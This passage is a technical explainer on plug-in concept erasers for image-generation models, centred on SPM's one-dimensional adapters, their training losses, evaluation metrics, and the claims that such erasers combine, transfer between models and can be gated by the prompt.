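# Plug-in concept erasers for image-generation models: can they be combined, switched on per prompt and reused on other models?

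## Image-generation models, concept erasure and adapters

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train such models on large collections of images from the web, so the models can reproduce things that somebody has good reason to keep out, such as a copyrighted cartoon character, a living painter's style, nudity or a memorised training image. Concept erasure means changing a model so that it no longer draws one chosen thing, the target concept, while its other outputs stay the same. The changed model draws a surrogate concept in place of the target, often whatever it produces for an empty prompt.

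A plug-in eraser removes a concept using an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented one such eraser, the concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. They proposed a library of erasers, each trained once for a single concept. Users could then pick the erasers that a given law or customer requires and add them to any of the many models derived from Stable Diffusion. The proposal depends on three claims, and stating them exactly requires some background on the models, the ways of editing them and the ways of scoring the results.

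### From prompt to picture

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) demonstrated that diffusion models can produce high-quality images, and Stable Diffusion works on the same principle. In training, a program takes a clean image and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$. The network outputs a guess at the noise, and training reduces the squared error of the guess:

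$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image, $c$ is the encoded prompt and $\theta$ is the network's weights. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. The network uses the same weights at every step, so an eraser inside it acts dozens of times on each image.

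Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process from pixels to a compressed "latent" space. An autoencoder shrinks the image, the denoising network (a U-Net, built mostly from convolutional layers) works on the smaller version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Based on the figures in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a 512-by-512 colour image becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each position, one forty-eighth as many numbers as the original.

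The prompt passes through a text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion 1.x is the text half of CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs to place a picture and its description close together in a shared space. SPM also uses CLIP to compare prompts with target concepts, and researchers use it to evaluate images generated after erasure.

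Inside the U-Net, cross-attention layers bring text and image together. Each position in the image grid yields a query vector, and each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) yields a key and a value:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The layer compares every query with every key, turns the similarities into attention weights that sum to one, and gives each position the weighted average of the values. When a prompt mentions a cat and a bird, the attention weights for "cat" concentrate where the cat appears, as the attention maps in *A-STAR* (2023) illustrate. The weight matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the keys and values from the text. They are an obvious place to erase a concept, and several erasure methods edit only these matrices.

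Classifier-free guidance then strengthens the prompt's hold on the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without its condition, by blanking the condition at random, and combined the two predictions at each generation step. With $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt and $\omega$ for the guidance scale, the combination is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+\omega\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

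(Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w=\omega-1$.) Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for some value without the prompt and 0.24 with it. At a scale of 7.5, the example setting on the model card, the guided value is 0.50. At scales above one, guidance also pushes the picture away from the unprompted prediction, as *Generative Models* (2026) states explicitly. This matters for erasure because guidance also amplifies any trace of the target left in $\epsilon(c)$.

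Newer models differ from Stable Diffusion 1.x in ways that matter for reusing an eraser. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) kept the U-Net but made it three times larger and added a second text encoder. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, has no U-Net. The company published no technical report, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design from the code. FLUX is a transformer in which text and image tokens attend to one another jointly, without separate cross-attention layers. The T5 language encoder supplies a vector for each token, and CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt. The network predicts a velocity, the direction of the straight line from noise to image, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.x predicts noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced much the same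 design in Stable Diffusion 3. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how, in some FLUX layers, text and image tokens pass through the same weights, so those layers contain no matrix for text alone. According to Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste*, the FLUX Dev version takes the guidance scale as an input and approximates the guided prediction in one pass, whereas older models compute two predictions and combine them.

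### Two aims and why they conflict

An eraser should remove the target concept, such as Snoopy, and preserve everything else the model can draw. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these aims erasure efficacy and prior preservation. Either is trivial to achieve alone, by damaging the model until it can't draw the target or by leaving the model unchanged. Achieving both is hard because concepts share weights.

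One matrix is enough to see this. Let $W$ be a matrix that multiplies text embeddings, such as $W_K$, and suppose we want the target embedding $c_{tar}$ to produce what the surrogate $c_{sur}$ used to produce. The smallest change to $W$ that achieves this is

$$\Delta=\frac{W(c_{sur}-c_{tar})\,c_{tar}^T}{\|c_{tar}\|^2}$$

The output for another concept $c_0$ also shifts, by $W(c_{sur}-c_{tar})$ times $(c_{tar}\cdot c_0)/\|c_{tar}\|^2$. If the embeddings of $c_0$ and the target have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6, $c_0$ gets 60% of the shift meant for the target. Erasing Snoopy therefore degrades images of Mickey Mouse much more than images of a legislator.

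To protect chosen concepts, Li, Wang and colleagues restrict $\Delta$ to the null space of those concepts, meaning the directions in which a change has no effect on any of them. The dimension of that space is the embedding dimension minus the number of independent concepts kept. Stable Diffusion 1.x has 768-dimensional embeddings, so keeping 768 independent concepts would leave no directions for the change. Long before that limit, the method has to approximate, and it preserves the concepts less well. Li, Wang and colleagues also show that in methods that only balance erasure against preservation, the preservation error cannot reach zero and accumulates as more target concepts are added.

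### Three ways to erase

*MapRoute* (Li, Liang and colleagues) sorts erasure methods into three families by how they obtain the change and where they put it.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training with a new objective and overwrites its weights. The standard example is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), whose loss, Ziv and Sharif note, many later methods reuse. ESD trains the edited network so that its prediction for the target prompt matches

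$$\epsilon^*(\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon^*(c)-\epsilon^*(\varnothing)]$$

where the star marks the frozen original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is guidance with the sign reversed. In the numerical example above, with $\eta=1$, the network would learn to output 0.16 where it used to output 0.24. Fine-tuning is flexible, but it needs many training steps, and nothing in this loss protects other concepts.

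Closed-form editing solves for the new weights directly, without training. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) minimises the sum of an erasure error and a preservation error over the matrices that process the text input, which is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Li, Wang and colleagues report that SPEED, their refinement of this approach, erases 100 concepts in five seconds. On U-Net models, these edits change the cross-attention matrices. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lack those matrices, so Ziv and Sharif edit the layers that first project the text into the network.

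Adapters leave the original weights unchanged and store the change separately. Examples include SPM and the method of Li, Liang and colleagues, which puts a small module directly after the text encoder. The line between adapters and fine-tuning is blurry. Li, Wang and colleagues count SPM among the training-based methods, which is reasonable because adapters and fine-tuning use much the same losses. Separate storage is the feature that matters for combining and reusing erasers, but it is also a weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues call external modules fragile in open-source settings, where anyone who has the files can leave the eraser out.

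Most adapters for these models are versions of LoRA, low-rank adaptation. LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix $W$ the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. With $r=1$ and a 3-by-3 matrix:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&6\\0&0&0\\-1&0&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

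The adapter in this example stores six numbers instead of nine. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-one adapter stores 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. $A$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and $B$ determines what it adds to the layer's output. For the input $(1,1,0)$, $A$ gives 1 and the adapter adds $(2,0,-1)$. For the input $(3,5,-1)$, $A$ gives 0 and the adapter adds nothing. SPM's adapters are rank-one, like this one. Adding $BA$ to $W$, which is called merging, makes the change permanent.

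### Scoring an eraser

Every measure of concept erasure leaves something out, so an eraser can look good or bad depending on which one a paper reports. Lyu and colleagues' results for erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are a good test case because they include several measures. They cover ESD, SPM and two other fine-tuning methods, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia.

| | CLIP score, Snoopy (lower is better) | CLIP error rate, Snoopy, % (higher is better) | FID, Mickey (lower is better) | FID against photographs (lower is better) |
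|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.43 | 0.62 | – | 13.24 |
| ESD | 44.50 | 77.62 | 129.07 | 13.68 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 5.50 | 110.85 | 15.42 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 0.25 | 53.64 | 16.84 |
| SPM | 55.48 | 20.12 | 28.39 | 13.24 |

The CLIP score is CLIP's measure of how similar an image is to the name of a concept. For the concept being erased, a lower score means better erasure. No particular score marks the point at which Snoopy is gone, and a low score can come from either a clean picture of something else or a smeared image. Scores also aren't comparable between papers. Unedited images of Snoopy score about 74 here, while Li, Liang and colleagues report 25 to 28 for unedited images in the styles of three artists.

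The CLIP error rate is the share of images that CLIP matches to the surrogate label when it must choose between the surrogate and the target. Despite the name, a higher rate means better erasure. SPM's 20.12% therefore means that CLIP still matched about four in five images to Snoopy. Lyu and colleagues judge the erasure sufficient from sample images, and they may be right, because CLIP must pick one of the two labels even when an image resembles neither. The rate also depends on the choice of surrogate, and it can contradict the CLIP score. When the same team erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Concept Ablation had a better CLIP score on Mickey than Selective Amnesia (56.14 against 60.93, where lower is better) but a much worse error rate (14.00% against 51.12%).

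FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. The meaning of a score depends on which sets are compared. Lyu and colleagues compare images of a non-target concept before and after erasure, so the FID of 129.07 for Mickey under ESD means that the edited model's Mickeys look very different from the original model's. Used this way, FID measures any kind of change, so a good Mickey in a new pose counts against an eraser just as a deformed one does.

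The other version of FID compares the edited model's images for some 30,000 everyday captions with real photographs. It can miss local damage almost completely. ESD raised this score only from 13.24 to 13.68 while it badly damaged the model's images of Mickey. After ESD had erased three characters, the score was better, at 13.46, although the FID for Pikachu, which was not a target, had risen from 72.18 to 137.23. A flat FID against photographs is therefore weak evidence that other concepts were preserved. Ziv and Sharif prefer HPSv2, a score that is trained on human preferences and takes the prompt into account.

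Classifier accuracy is easier to interpret. Li, Liang and colleagues erase one of ten object classes, generate 200 images per class, and classify them with CLIP. Accuracy should fall on the erased class and stay high on the nine kept classes. It should also fall on synonyms of the target; otherwise, the eraser has removed only the word, not the concept. But an unrecognisable image counts as a successful erasure, and accuracy on kept classes covers only the classes tested, some of which are easy to preserve, such as trucks and ships when the target is a bird.

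For people and nudity, specialised detectors replace CLIP, and the results depend on how detections are counted. Lyu and colleagues count exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector. Ziv and Sharif count images with at least one explicit detection. In a stricter variant, they generate five images per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any image is flagged. If 5% of an eraser's images were flagged and the five draws were independent, about 23% of prompts would fail under this stricter rule.

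To get one number, Li, Liang and colleagues take a harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Acc}_{erased}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{Acc}_{kept}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Acc}_{synonyms}}}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest term, so an eraser cannot make up for failure on one aim with success on another. In the paper's test, after SPM was used to erase "airplane", accuracy was still 97.50% on airplanes and 97.67% on synonyms, and it was 99.00% on the kept classes. These results give a harmonic mean of 3.58 out of 100, where an ordinary average would be about 35. Readers cannot tell from the harmonic mean alone which aim failed. A low score also doesn't mean the same as no erasure, since the unedited model would score about 6.4 by the same formula, which is higher than SPM. The component accuracies are also worth checking because the harmonic means printed for two other methods on the airplane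 task do not follow from the accuracies printed beside them. For one version of ESD, the paper gives 74.98, but the formula gives about 22.

### The three claims

Lyu and colleagues claim that SPMs combine freely, that they work on other models without retraining, and that the prompt can regulate their strength. They do not specify how well SPMs must perform for these claims to hold. The natural baseline is a single eraser running at full strength on the model it was trained for, and comparing SPMs against it would make the claims testable.

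1. Erasers combine. Train several erasers separately, one concept each, on the same base model, and run them together with no further training. Each target stays as thoroughly erased as it was under its own eraser alone, and images of other concepts change hardly more than they did with one eraser. A target that comes back when other erasers join it would refute this, and so would damage to bystanders that keeps growing with the number of erasers.

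2. Erasers transfer. Take an eraser trained on a base model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and load its weights, unchanged, into a derivative model, one that somebody made by fine-tuning the base model and that has the same layers and shapes. The eraser removes its target there as well as it did at home, with as little harm to the rest. A derivative model that goes on drawing the target would refute this. Training a new eraser on SDXL or FLUX by the same method is porting, and however well it goes, it is no evidence of transfer, because no trained weights have moved.

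3. Erasers can be gated. A rule computed from the prompt can set each eraser's strength, close to full when the prompt calls for the target and close to zero when it does not. The gated eraser removes as much as an ungated one and disturbs other images less. Two kinds of prompt could refute this: one that describes the target without naming it, keeps the gate low and gets the forbidden picture, and a harmless one that happens to resemble the target, opens the gate and gets a spoiled picture.

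## How a one-dimensional eraser works and is trained

All three claims concern the same small calculation, which SPM adds to layer after layer of the U-Net. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into the output $Wx$. SPM leaves $W$ as it is and adds a second term:

$$y=Wx+(v_{reg}^{T}x)\,v_{sig}$$

The vector $v_{reg}$, which Lyu and colleagues call the regulator, is as long as the input $x$. Its dot product with $x$ is a single number that measures how strongly the target concept is present. The vector $v_{sig}$, the erasing signal, is as long as the output and holds the correction, which the layer scales by this number before adding it. This is LoRA with rank one, where $v_{sig}$ is $B$ and $v_{reg}^T$ is $A$. The name "semipermeable membrane" describes the goal, which is to block the target concept and let others through.

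### An example in two dimensions

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_{reg}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad v_{sig}=\begin{pmatrix}-3\\-6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the target concept enters this layer as $(2,1)$, and the surrogate would make the layer output $(1,1)$. The eraser then treats three inputs as follows.

| Input | $Wx$ | Reading $v_{reg}^Tx$ | Output with the eraser |
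|---|---|---|---|
| Target $(2,1)$ | $(4,7)$ | 1 | $(1,1)$ |
| Unrelated concept $(1,-2)$ | $(-3,1)$ | 0 | $(-3,1)$ |
| Similar concept $(1,2)$ | $(5,5)$ | 0.8 | $(2.6,0.2)$ |

The target gets the full correction and the unrelated concept gets none. The similar concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target and gets 80% of the correction, the same spillover as in a direct edit of $W$.

A different regulator could spare the similar concept. With $v_{reg}=(2/3,-1/3)$, the reading is still 1 on the target and falls to 0 on $(1,2)$, but it rises to 4/3 on the unrelated input $(1,-2)$. In two dimensions, a regulator can give zero along only one direction, so it cannot spare both inputs. Real layers have hundreds of input dimensions, so a regulator can spare many more concepts at once, but the reading is still a linear function of the input. Doubling the input therefore doubles the correction,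 reversing the input reverses it, and the eraser has no threshold below which it switches off.

*Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (2025) objects to this property. It argues that updating only the cross-attention layers is mathematically the same as adding linear modules to their weights, and that such modules may be unable to preserve a diverse set of other concepts. It proposes nonlinear gates instead. The objection is stronger against a single SPM layer than against the whole eraser, because SPM also changes layers outside cross-attention and the U-Net applies nonlinear functions between layers.

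### Where the vectors sit

Lyu and colleagues add a pair of vectors to the linear and convolution layers of the U-Net. The same formula applies to convolutions because a convolution multiplies each small patch of its input grid by a matrix. In the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, the regulator's input is the embedding of a prompt token, so its output depends on the words. In most other layers, the input is a set of image features at one position, so the output depends on the image being formed. An SPM covers both the cross-attention layers and the other layers, whereas *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes two separate versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits erasing artists' styles, while ESD-u changes the remaining layers and suits erasing nudity.

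The vectors add about 0.05% to the number of parameters. CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, trains SPMs for content moderation and merges them as it would merge LoRAs. The documentation with its copy of the code puts an eraser for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 1.7 megabytes. At four bytes per number, that is some 425,000 numbers, or 0.05% of a U-Net with about 860 million. (The same documentation also gives a figure of 0.5%, which does not fit the file size.)

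Training starts with $v_{sig}$ at zero and $v_{reg}$ at small random values, so the model with the eraser initially behaves exactly like the original. If both vectors started at zero, neither would ever change. The gradient for $v_{sig}$ is proportional to the reading and the gradient for $v_{reg}$ is proportional to $v_{sig}$, so both gradients would stay at zero.

### The erasing loss

The training objective begins as a rule about concepts. When the prompt asks for the target, the model should behave according to

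$$c_{tar}\leftarrow c_{sur}-\eta\,(c_{tar}-c_{sur})$$

The formula gives a point past the surrogate, on the side away from the target. The setting $\eta$ is how far past the surrogate that point lies, as a multiple of the distance between the surrogate and the target.

Concepts cannot be subtracted from one another directly, but noise predictions can. Write $\epsilon^*(c)$ for the frozen model's prediction for prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_{SPM}(c)$ for the prediction with the eraser in place, both for the same noisy image and the same step. Putting predictions in place of concepts gives the goal

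$$g=\epsilon^*(c_{sur})-\eta\,[\epsilon^*(c_{tar})-\epsilon^*(c_{sur})]$$

and the erasing loss is the squared distance from it:

$$L_{era}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{SPM}(c_{tar})-g\|^2$$

The substitution makes sense because of what a noise prediction represents. Up to a negative factor, it is the gradient of the log probability of the noisy image $z_t$ given the prompt. Adding and subtracting predictions therefore corresponds to multiplying and dividing probabilities, and the goal $g$ corresponds to a distribution proportional to

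$$p(z_t\mid c_{sur})\left(\frac{p(z_t\mid c_{sur})}{p(z_t\mid c_{tar})}\right)^{\eta}$$

This is high for images that are likely under the surrogate prompt and unlikely under the target prompt. At $\eta=0$ the fraction drops out, and the eraser only imitates the surrogate.

An $\eta$ above zero moves the training goal past the surrogate, which leaves a margin for imperfect training once guidance is applied. In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.20 for the empty prompt, which serves as the surrogate, and 0.24 for the target. At $\eta=0$ the goal is 0.20. If training covers only half the distance, the prediction stops at 0.22, and guidance at a scale of 7.5 raises it to 0.35, well back towards the target. At $\eta=1$ the goal is 0.16. Half the distance now ends at 0.20, the same as the prediction for the empty prompt, so guidance has no difference to amplify.

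When the surrogate is the empty prompt, this loss is the same as the one *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced for ESD. SPM generalises it by allowing any surrogate. Lyu and colleagues use this to redirect Wonder Woman to Gal Gadot, Luke Skywalker to Darth Vader, and the Joker to either Heath Ledger or Batman. They use the empty prompt in all their other experiments so that they don't have to choose a surrogate for each target, since the right choice is ambiguous for something like an artist's style.

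The empty prompt is a convenient surrogate, but it may erase the target slightly less thoroughly than other surrogates. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses a different erasure method, compares surrogates on five object classes. After erasure, a classifier still recognised the target in 7.38% of images on average with the empty prompt, 6.20% with random surrogates and 4.61% with surrogates chosen by the paper's own procedure. Accuracy on the kept classes differed by less than one point. Nobody has shown that the same ordering holds for SPM, but the test gives no reason to think that the empty prompt is the best choice.

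### Why training needs no images

The erasing loss compares the network's output with the eraser to the output of the frozen original, so it needs no reference picture. Ordinary training instead compares the network's prediction with the noise that a program added to a photograph. *CRCE* (2025) explains that, at each step of ESD, the program generates a noisy latent, feeds it to both copies of the model along with a prompt containing the target, and uses the frozen copy to steer the other away from the target. Erasing Snoopy therefore requires only the word "Snoopy", provided that the original model can already draw him.

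Much of the work in other methods is generating images for training. To run Concept Ablation, Lyu and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for each surrogate and then generated 1,000 images from them. For Selective Amnesia, they put image generation alone at more than 80 GPU-hours. They also argue that a few thousand hand-made prompts cover a small and possibly biased part of what the model can draw, and that relearning from them distorts the rest.

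### Latent Anchoring

Like ESD's loss, the erasing loss does nothing to protect other concepts, such as Mickey Mouse or a legislator. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) notes that the gradients of linear layers lie in the span of their inputs, which helps to explain the damage. For an SPM layer, the gradient of $v_{reg}$ is a multiple of the input $x$, so each training example pushes the regulator along the inputs that example produces. This holds only approximately for SPM, because Lyu and colleagues use an optimiser that rescales each coordinate. If every example is a Snoopy prompt, the regulator comes to respond to everything in those inputs, including outlines and backgrounds that other pictures share. It stops responding to other inputs only if training includes them.

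Ideally, the eraser would change nothing for any other prompt. Over the space $\mathcal{C}$ of all concepts that the text encoder can represent, that means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\,\|\epsilon_{SPM}(c)-\epsilon^*(c)\|^2$$

No program can run through all of $\mathcal{C}$. The aim also partly contradicts the erasing loss, since $\mathcal{C}$ includes the target and its synonyms. Latent Anchoring, the paper's solution, draws a few text embeddings at each step, and it draws them more often the less they resemble the target:

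$$P(c\mid c_{tar})\propto\left(1-\frac{|c\cdot c_{tar}|}{\|c\|\,\|c_{tar}\|}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fraction is the absolute cosine similarity between the two embeddings. At $\alpha=1$, the value used in the paper, an embedding with a similarity of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9 and one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.1, so the program draws the first nine times as often. At $\alpha=2$ the ratio would be 81 to 1, and at $\alpha=0$ similarity would have no effect. The embeddings come from the text encoder's continuous space, so they need not correspond to any phrase a person would write.

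For the embeddings drawn this way, the anchoring loss penalises any difference that the eraser makes, and the total loss adds the two parts:

$$L_{anc}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\,\|\epsilon_{SPM}(c)-\epsilon^*(c)\|^2,\qquad L=L_{era}+\lambda L_{anc}$$

This also needs no images, because the frozen model again supplies the reference. The weight $\lambda$ is 1,000. Both losses square the error, so a deviation on an anchor adds as much to the total loss as a shortfall on the target about 32 times as large. In the running example, the eraser has to lower one value by 0.08, from 0.24 to 0.16. Leaving it unchanged would add as much to the loss as shifting an anchor's prediction by 0.0025.

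The probability formula rarely selects concepts close to the target as anchors to protect, because Lyu and colleagues want synonyms of the target to change along with it. But a separate concept can be as close to the target as a synonym is. In their samples, an eraser for "Mickey" also removes "Mickey Mouse", as intended, and largely preserves "mouse". It also degrades Minnie, which they list as a failure case, though they add that people may disagree about whether an eraser for Mickey should affect her. Cosine similarity cannot settle that question, and Latent Anchoring has no way to specify that Minnie must stay, so anyone who wants to protect a particular nearby concept would have to add it to the anchors by hand.

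### Settings and cost

The standard schedule has 3,000 steps, with $\eta=1$ and a learning rate of 0.0001. Each step uses one training example for the target and four anchor embeddings, or 12,000 anchors in all. Training takes 1.2 hours per concept on one A100 GPU, compared with 0.7 hours for fine-tuning with ESD, so an SPM saves time only if people reuse it.

Lyu and colleagues report that they did not search carefully for these settings, but they changed them for some tasks. For nudity they trained for 15,000 steps with $\eta=3$ and $\lambda=100$, then doubled the eraser's strength when generating images. They also recommend doubling the strength for artists' styles. A concept that prompts can imply without naming evidently needs stronger erasure and a weaker constraint on it than a cartoon character does.

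### Is one dimension enough?

A wider eraser would replace each vector with a matrix of $d$ columns, so the layer takes $d$ readings and adds $d$ corrections. Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The CLIP error rate on Mickey, where higher means better erasure, was 13.50%, 15.25%, 14.88% and 16.62%, respectively. The FID, used here to measure unintended changes to other concepts, stayed between 31.21 and 32.08 for Snoopy and between 10.67 and 11.94 for legislators. Lyu and colleagues see no trend and conclude that one dimension is enough.

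The test could not detect a small advantage for wider erasers, because the gap between the lowest and highest error rates is only 25 images out of 800 and all the images come from a single random seed. More importantly, CLIP still matched over 80% of the images to Mickey at every width, so something other than width may have limited all four erasers. Possible causes are Latent Anchoring and Facilitated Transport, both of which were active. Facilitated Transport weakens an SPM when the prompt looks unrelated to its target. Mickey is also an easy case because he is a single named character with a fixed appearance. *DyME* (2025), a later method that also trains one adapter per concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4, uses rank 8, though that choice alone does not show that the method needs a rank above 1.

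### How hard to push

The test of $\eta$ shows a much clearer effect. With Snoopy as the target, Lyu and colleagues varied the setting from 0.5 to 10.

| $\eta$ | CLIP score, Snoopy (lower is better) | CLIP error rate, Snoopy, % (higher is better) | FID, Mickey | FID, Spongebob | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.49 | 18.13 | 27.06 | 30.44 | 9.76 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 55.48 | 20.12 | 28.39 | 30.75 | 10.11 | 7.40 |
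| 3 | 52.86 | 31.75 | 28.90 | 32.41 | 11.65 | 8.66 |
| 10 | 50.59 | 41.38 | 29.80 | 33.75 | 12.57 | 10.08 |

Raising $\eta$ from 0.5 to 10 more than doubles the error rate, while the FID for Mickey and Spongebob rises by about 10%. The FID for legislators, the most distant concept, rises by 55%, the largest proportional increase, though from a very low base. The FID against photographs barely changes, from 13.24 to 13.26, but most of the damage that ESD did didn't show up in that measure either.

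On these figures, the default of $\eta=1$ looks conservative. Raising it to 10 would double the error rate on Snoopy while increasing Mickey's FID by 1.4. SPM's error rate would still be far below the 77.62% that ESD reached on the same target. The side effects probably grow so slowly because the anchoring loss keeps the anchors close to the original model, however strong the erasing loss is.

The penalty for a large $\eta$ depends on the model and is not always mild. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same kind of negative guidance to autoregressive models, which generate an image as a sequence of tokens. A larger $\eta$ generally erases more on these models too, but large values markedly worsen FID on EMU3-Gen, and the best balance on Liquid lies between 2 and 3. Anyone who ports SPM's training method to another model may therefore need to choose a new $\eta$.

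### Receler: an eraser after the layer

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) also builds a small eraser around this loss, but leaves the inside of every layer unchanged. It places a module after each cross-attention layer of the U-Net and adds the module's output to the layer's output. The modules amount to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters, about seven times SPM's share.

The eraser is placed at the output of a cross-attention layer so that it can also handle paraphrases, which some erasers miss. Some methods edit only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices that process the text. According to Huang and colleagues, these methods learn to disconnect particular words, so a model with "car" erased may still draw a jeep. At the layer's output, the text has already shaped the image features, so an eraser there can act on the visual concept regardless of the wording. SPM partly addresses the same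 problem in a different way, since many of its vectors also act on image features.

Receler's basic loss is ESD's, applied to the model's prediction with the eraser modules attached. The model also generates the noisy training images with the eraser attached, using the target concept as the prompt, so the images reflect what the partly erased model currently draws.

Huang and colleagues also trained the whole model with this loss, so their results separate the effect of the adapter from that of the objective. They erased each of ten object classes in turn and used a detector to look for the objects in the images. After full fine-tuning, the target still appeared for 39.4% of paraphrased prompts, and the kept classes appeared for 75.2% of theirs. When only the small adapter modules were trained with the same loss, these figures were 34.9% and 77.4%. The adapter did slightly better on both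 measures, so a small eraser can be as effective as full fine-tuning. Most of Receler's final performance, 17.6% and 82.1%, comes from adding a penalty that confines the eraser to part of the image and training against prompts optimised to bring the target back.

### What the design permits

SPM erasers can be combined because each one adds its own correction term to $Wx$. All erasers for a given layer have vectors of the same dimensions, so a program can add the terms of any number of erasers, in any order, and later remove them.

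Erasers can interfere with each other even though their terms can be added. Each eraser changes the input to later layers, and other erasers in those layers read that input. In the two-dimensional example, the first eraser changed the layer's output from $(4,7)$ to $(1,1)$. If a second eraser in the next layer has the regulator $(0.7,-0.4)$, its reading is 0 for $(4,7)$ but 0.3 for $(1,1)$, so it is inactive on the original model but becomes active when the first eraser is running. Latent Anchoring does not prevent this, because it compares each eraser only with the unmodified model. Having few parameters does not prevent it either, because a rank-one term can be large if the entries in its vectors are large.

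An eraser can transfer to a derivative model because the layers have the same shape, so the vectors fit. The formula then works with the new matrix $\widetilde W$ in place of $W$. SDXL has different layers, so an eraser for Stable Diffusion 1.4 will not load in it.

Lyu and colleagues describe SPMs as learnt in a "model-independent manner", but the loss does not support this, because every term in it contains the predictions of one particular base model. The regulator detects the target only if the derivative model still represents it along roughly the same direction. If fine-tuning had turned the target's input from $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$, the reading in the example would drop from 1 to 0.8. The erasing signal has a similar weakness, since it holds the step from the base model's output to the surrogate's, and the same step can lead to a different output in a changed model. Most fine-tuning may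 well change the model little enough that both vectors remain usable, but only tests on derivative models can establish that.

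## Adding erasers together

To run several SPMs at once, a program adds up their corrections in every layer:

$$y=Wx+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,(v_{reg,i}^{T}x)\,v_{sig,i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of erasers and $\gamma_i$ is the strength of eraser $i$. Combining erasers this way is called composition, and each eraser stays in its own file. The vectors can always be added, but this does not establish the first claim, that erasers work as well together as alone, because Lyu and colleagues train each eraser separately.

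### Composition, merging and joint training

Composing erasers is one of several ways to erase multiple targets. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) also lists merging adapters and sharing them between concepts. The oldest way is joint training, in which one set of weights learns the whole list of targets. Conflicts between targets show up in the loss, so training can reduce them, but any change to the list requires retraining. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that with long lists, training on the targets one after another makes the model forget what it learned earlier, while training on all of them in parallel makes them interfere with each other.

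Merging, like composition, starts from separately trained adapters, but it combines them into a single weight matrix. If the merge is a plain sum and the strengths are fixed, the result is identical to composition, because $(W+\sum_i\gamma_i v_{sig,i}v_{reg,i}^T)\,x$ is the formula above with the brackets moved. This kind of merging therefore leaves any interference unchanged, but it does save time. Lyu and colleagues report that each separate SPM adds 0.15 seconds to an image that otherwise takes 3 seconds, so twenty of them double the wait. However, merging also gives every prompt the same mixture of erasers, which *DyME* calls static erasure.

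Many merging methods don't use a plain sum. *Mosaic* (2026) averaged the LoRAs of an earlier method, EraseAnything, with equal weights to create multi-concept baselines for a diffusion transformer. Averaging $k$ adapters applies each at $1/k$ of its strength.

MACE, the method of Lu and colleagues, has a more careful procedure with three steps:

1. A closed-form edit of $W_K$ and $W_V$ removes traces of the targets from the other words in a prompt. Each token in the text encoder absorbs information from the tokens before it, so the marker that ends a prompt can hold enough of the word "puppy" for the model to draw one.
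2. A separate LoRA for each target learns to suppress the attention that the target's words receive in the part of the image that shows it.
3. A least-squares problem fuses the LoRAs into one matrix $W^*$:

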